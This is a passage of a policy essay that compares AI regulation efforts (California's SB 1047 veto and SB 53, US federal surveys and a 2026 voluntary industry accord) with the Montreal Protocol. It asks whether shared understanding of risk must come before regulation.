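California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, undergo yearly outside audits from 2026, and protect employees who reported dangers. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

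Computer scientists divided over the bill much as they had over the extinction statement. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer vision researcher, opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also objected, but Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he made two arguments from the wider dispute. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and that its coverage did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, which is close to what critics of extinction talk had been urging. He also refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. This is a version of the precondition claim, since it makes the law wait for better shared evidence. Yet he agreed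 with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he and the legislature shared the concern but disagreed on the measure.

Newsom then asked a group of experts to supply the missing analysis. Li, who had opposed the bill, helped lead the group. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protections, outside assessment and a system for reporting incidents. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, drew on the report for Senate Bill 53. Newsom signed the resulting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in late September 2025. Carnegie California (2025) presents it as one of the policy innovations that could shape AI's future.

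The new law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents. It leaves out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and broad liability. Anthropic endorsed it, though some in the industry still wanted federal rules instead of state ones.

Here a joint expert document came before the measure, and it brought together people who had been on opposite sides a year earlier. Among the AI cases, this is the best support for the weak form. But the bill's content also changed, and a law that required less of companies would probably have found more support even without an expert group. Agreement also wasn't strictly necessary, since the legislature had passed the first bill by wide margins during the dispute, and a different governor could have signed it.

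The second law deals only with catastrophic risk. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the weeks around his veto, many of them about present harms such as deepfakes. Because the legislature handled the two kinds of risk in separate laws, it did not have to rank them, and the two communities did not have to combine their concerns.

### Washington has public agreement and a voluntary accord

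American voters agree more about AI regulation than their representatives do. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for regulation, so the survey's wording deserves some suspicion. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of Republicans and Democrats surveyed in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts favoured a federal agency to regulate AI and tests for programs that make critical decisions. These surveys gave respondents arguments for and against each proposal, which makes the results somewhat firmer than an ordinary poll's.

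Congress once came close to a shared view. In 2024, House party leaders appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations, according to NOTUS. No general AI law followed, which Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, blames on the hands-off approach President Trump took at the start of his term. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images published without consent and which the House approved 409 to 2. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have blocked most state AI rules for ten years.

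Some legislators have taken up both kinds of risk at once. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced one bill to protect children from chatbots and another to evaluate advanced AI systems, as Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reports. Members of both parties floated further proposals after the summer's incidents, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

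On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, though Trump described it as morally binding.

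The accord is an incompletely theorized agreement. Trump and Anthropic's chief executive had disagreed that month over whether the warnings of catastrophe were a hoax, but both could accept the text because it did not require either to adopt the other's view of the danger. It also avoids questions that would have divided them, such as who may stop a company from releasing a dangerous system. The public, most of whom wanted binding rules, was not a party to the accord.

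The main federal dispute is over who should regulate. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) notes that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but there is little consensus on how to do it or whom to trust with it. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules. Another 37% wanted federal rules alone, the approach Trump preferred, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*. A recent House bill pairs national safety guidelines with limits on states' power to regulate AI developers, so a legislator who wants the guidelines may still vote against the bill because of the limits.

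Other obstacles would remain even if everyone agreed about the risks. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and a president can veto them. AI companies and investors are spending heavily on the midterm elections. Voters have given Congress little reason to hurry, since few rank AI among their most important issues. Americans seem to expect that officials often won't do what most people want. According to Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), respondents in the same series of surveys in competitive districts estimated that federal officials make the decision most people would make only 35% of the time.

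### The ozone treaty came before the science was settled

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. For more than a decade, scientists revised their forecasts of the damage up and down.

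In 1985, British researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about the cause. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in air currents or the solar cycle. The negotiators deliberately set the Antarctic findings aside because waiting for an explanation could have stalled the talks.

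They also disagreed about policy. The United States wanted deep cuts leading to a near-total phase-out, while the European Community, whose companies exported large quantities of CFCs, preferred to cap production capacity. On 16 September 1987 some two dozen governments signed a compromise to freeze consumption and then halve it by about the end of the century. The main scientific agreement came after the signing. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown research aircraft through the ozone hole announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, and in March 1988 an international panel confirmed that ozone was also declining beyond Antarctica.

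However, about 150 scientists had produced a joint assessment of the ozone layer shortly before the final negotiations, and few serious participants doubted that CFCs could destroy ozone. They disputed how much damage the gases had done, how much they would do, and how fast. So the case counts against the strong form of the precondition claim but is compatible with the weak form.

The treaty's design made the lack of agreement matter less. The parties had to review the limits at least every four years in light of new assessments, and they strengthened them in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty gave reluctant governments a reason to join. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within several years if regulation created a market for them. AI has no such substitute, and governments' worry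 that restraining their own developers will give rivals an advantage is greater than it was with refrigerants.

### Who could block the measure

| Case | Main disagreement | When agreement came | Was shared understanding necessary or sufficient? | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding rules for general-purpose models, and police use of facial recognition | On the text, with the measure; on the risks, never | Not necessary; sufficiency untested | Missing technical standards, fear of falling behind economically |
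| California, 2024 and 2025 | Evidence for catastrophe, which models to cover, liability | Partly before the second law, through an expert group | Neither, though probably helpful in 2025 | The governor's veto, industry opposition |
| US federal policy | Who should regulate, and whether rules should bind | Among voters, before; among signatories, with the accord | Not sufficient; not necessary for the accord | The president, Senate rules, campaign money, AI's low rank among voters' concerns |
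| Montreal Protocol | Cause and extent of ozone loss, depth of cuts | On the cause of the ozone hole, after signing | Not necessary; some common ground helped | European producers' interests, the need for substitutes |

The number of people who could block a measure predicts these outcomes better than broad agreement on the risk does. Three large EU governments resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, but they lacked the votes to impose their view and settled for a compromise. In California, one governor could veto a bill that a large legislative majority had passed. In Washington, either the president or a group of 41 senators can stop a bill that most voters want. The ozone treaty bound only countries that chose to join, so its drafters had to make joining attractive.

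Agreement may still matter because it can change what officials do. Newsom signed an AI bill after receiving an expert report, though the bill was also milder than the one he had vetoed. In 1987, some Reagan administration officials wanted a much weaker treaty on CFCs, but the American position survived, and its defenders could cite an earlier scientific assessment. In both cases, the agreement that mattered was among a few people close to the decision.
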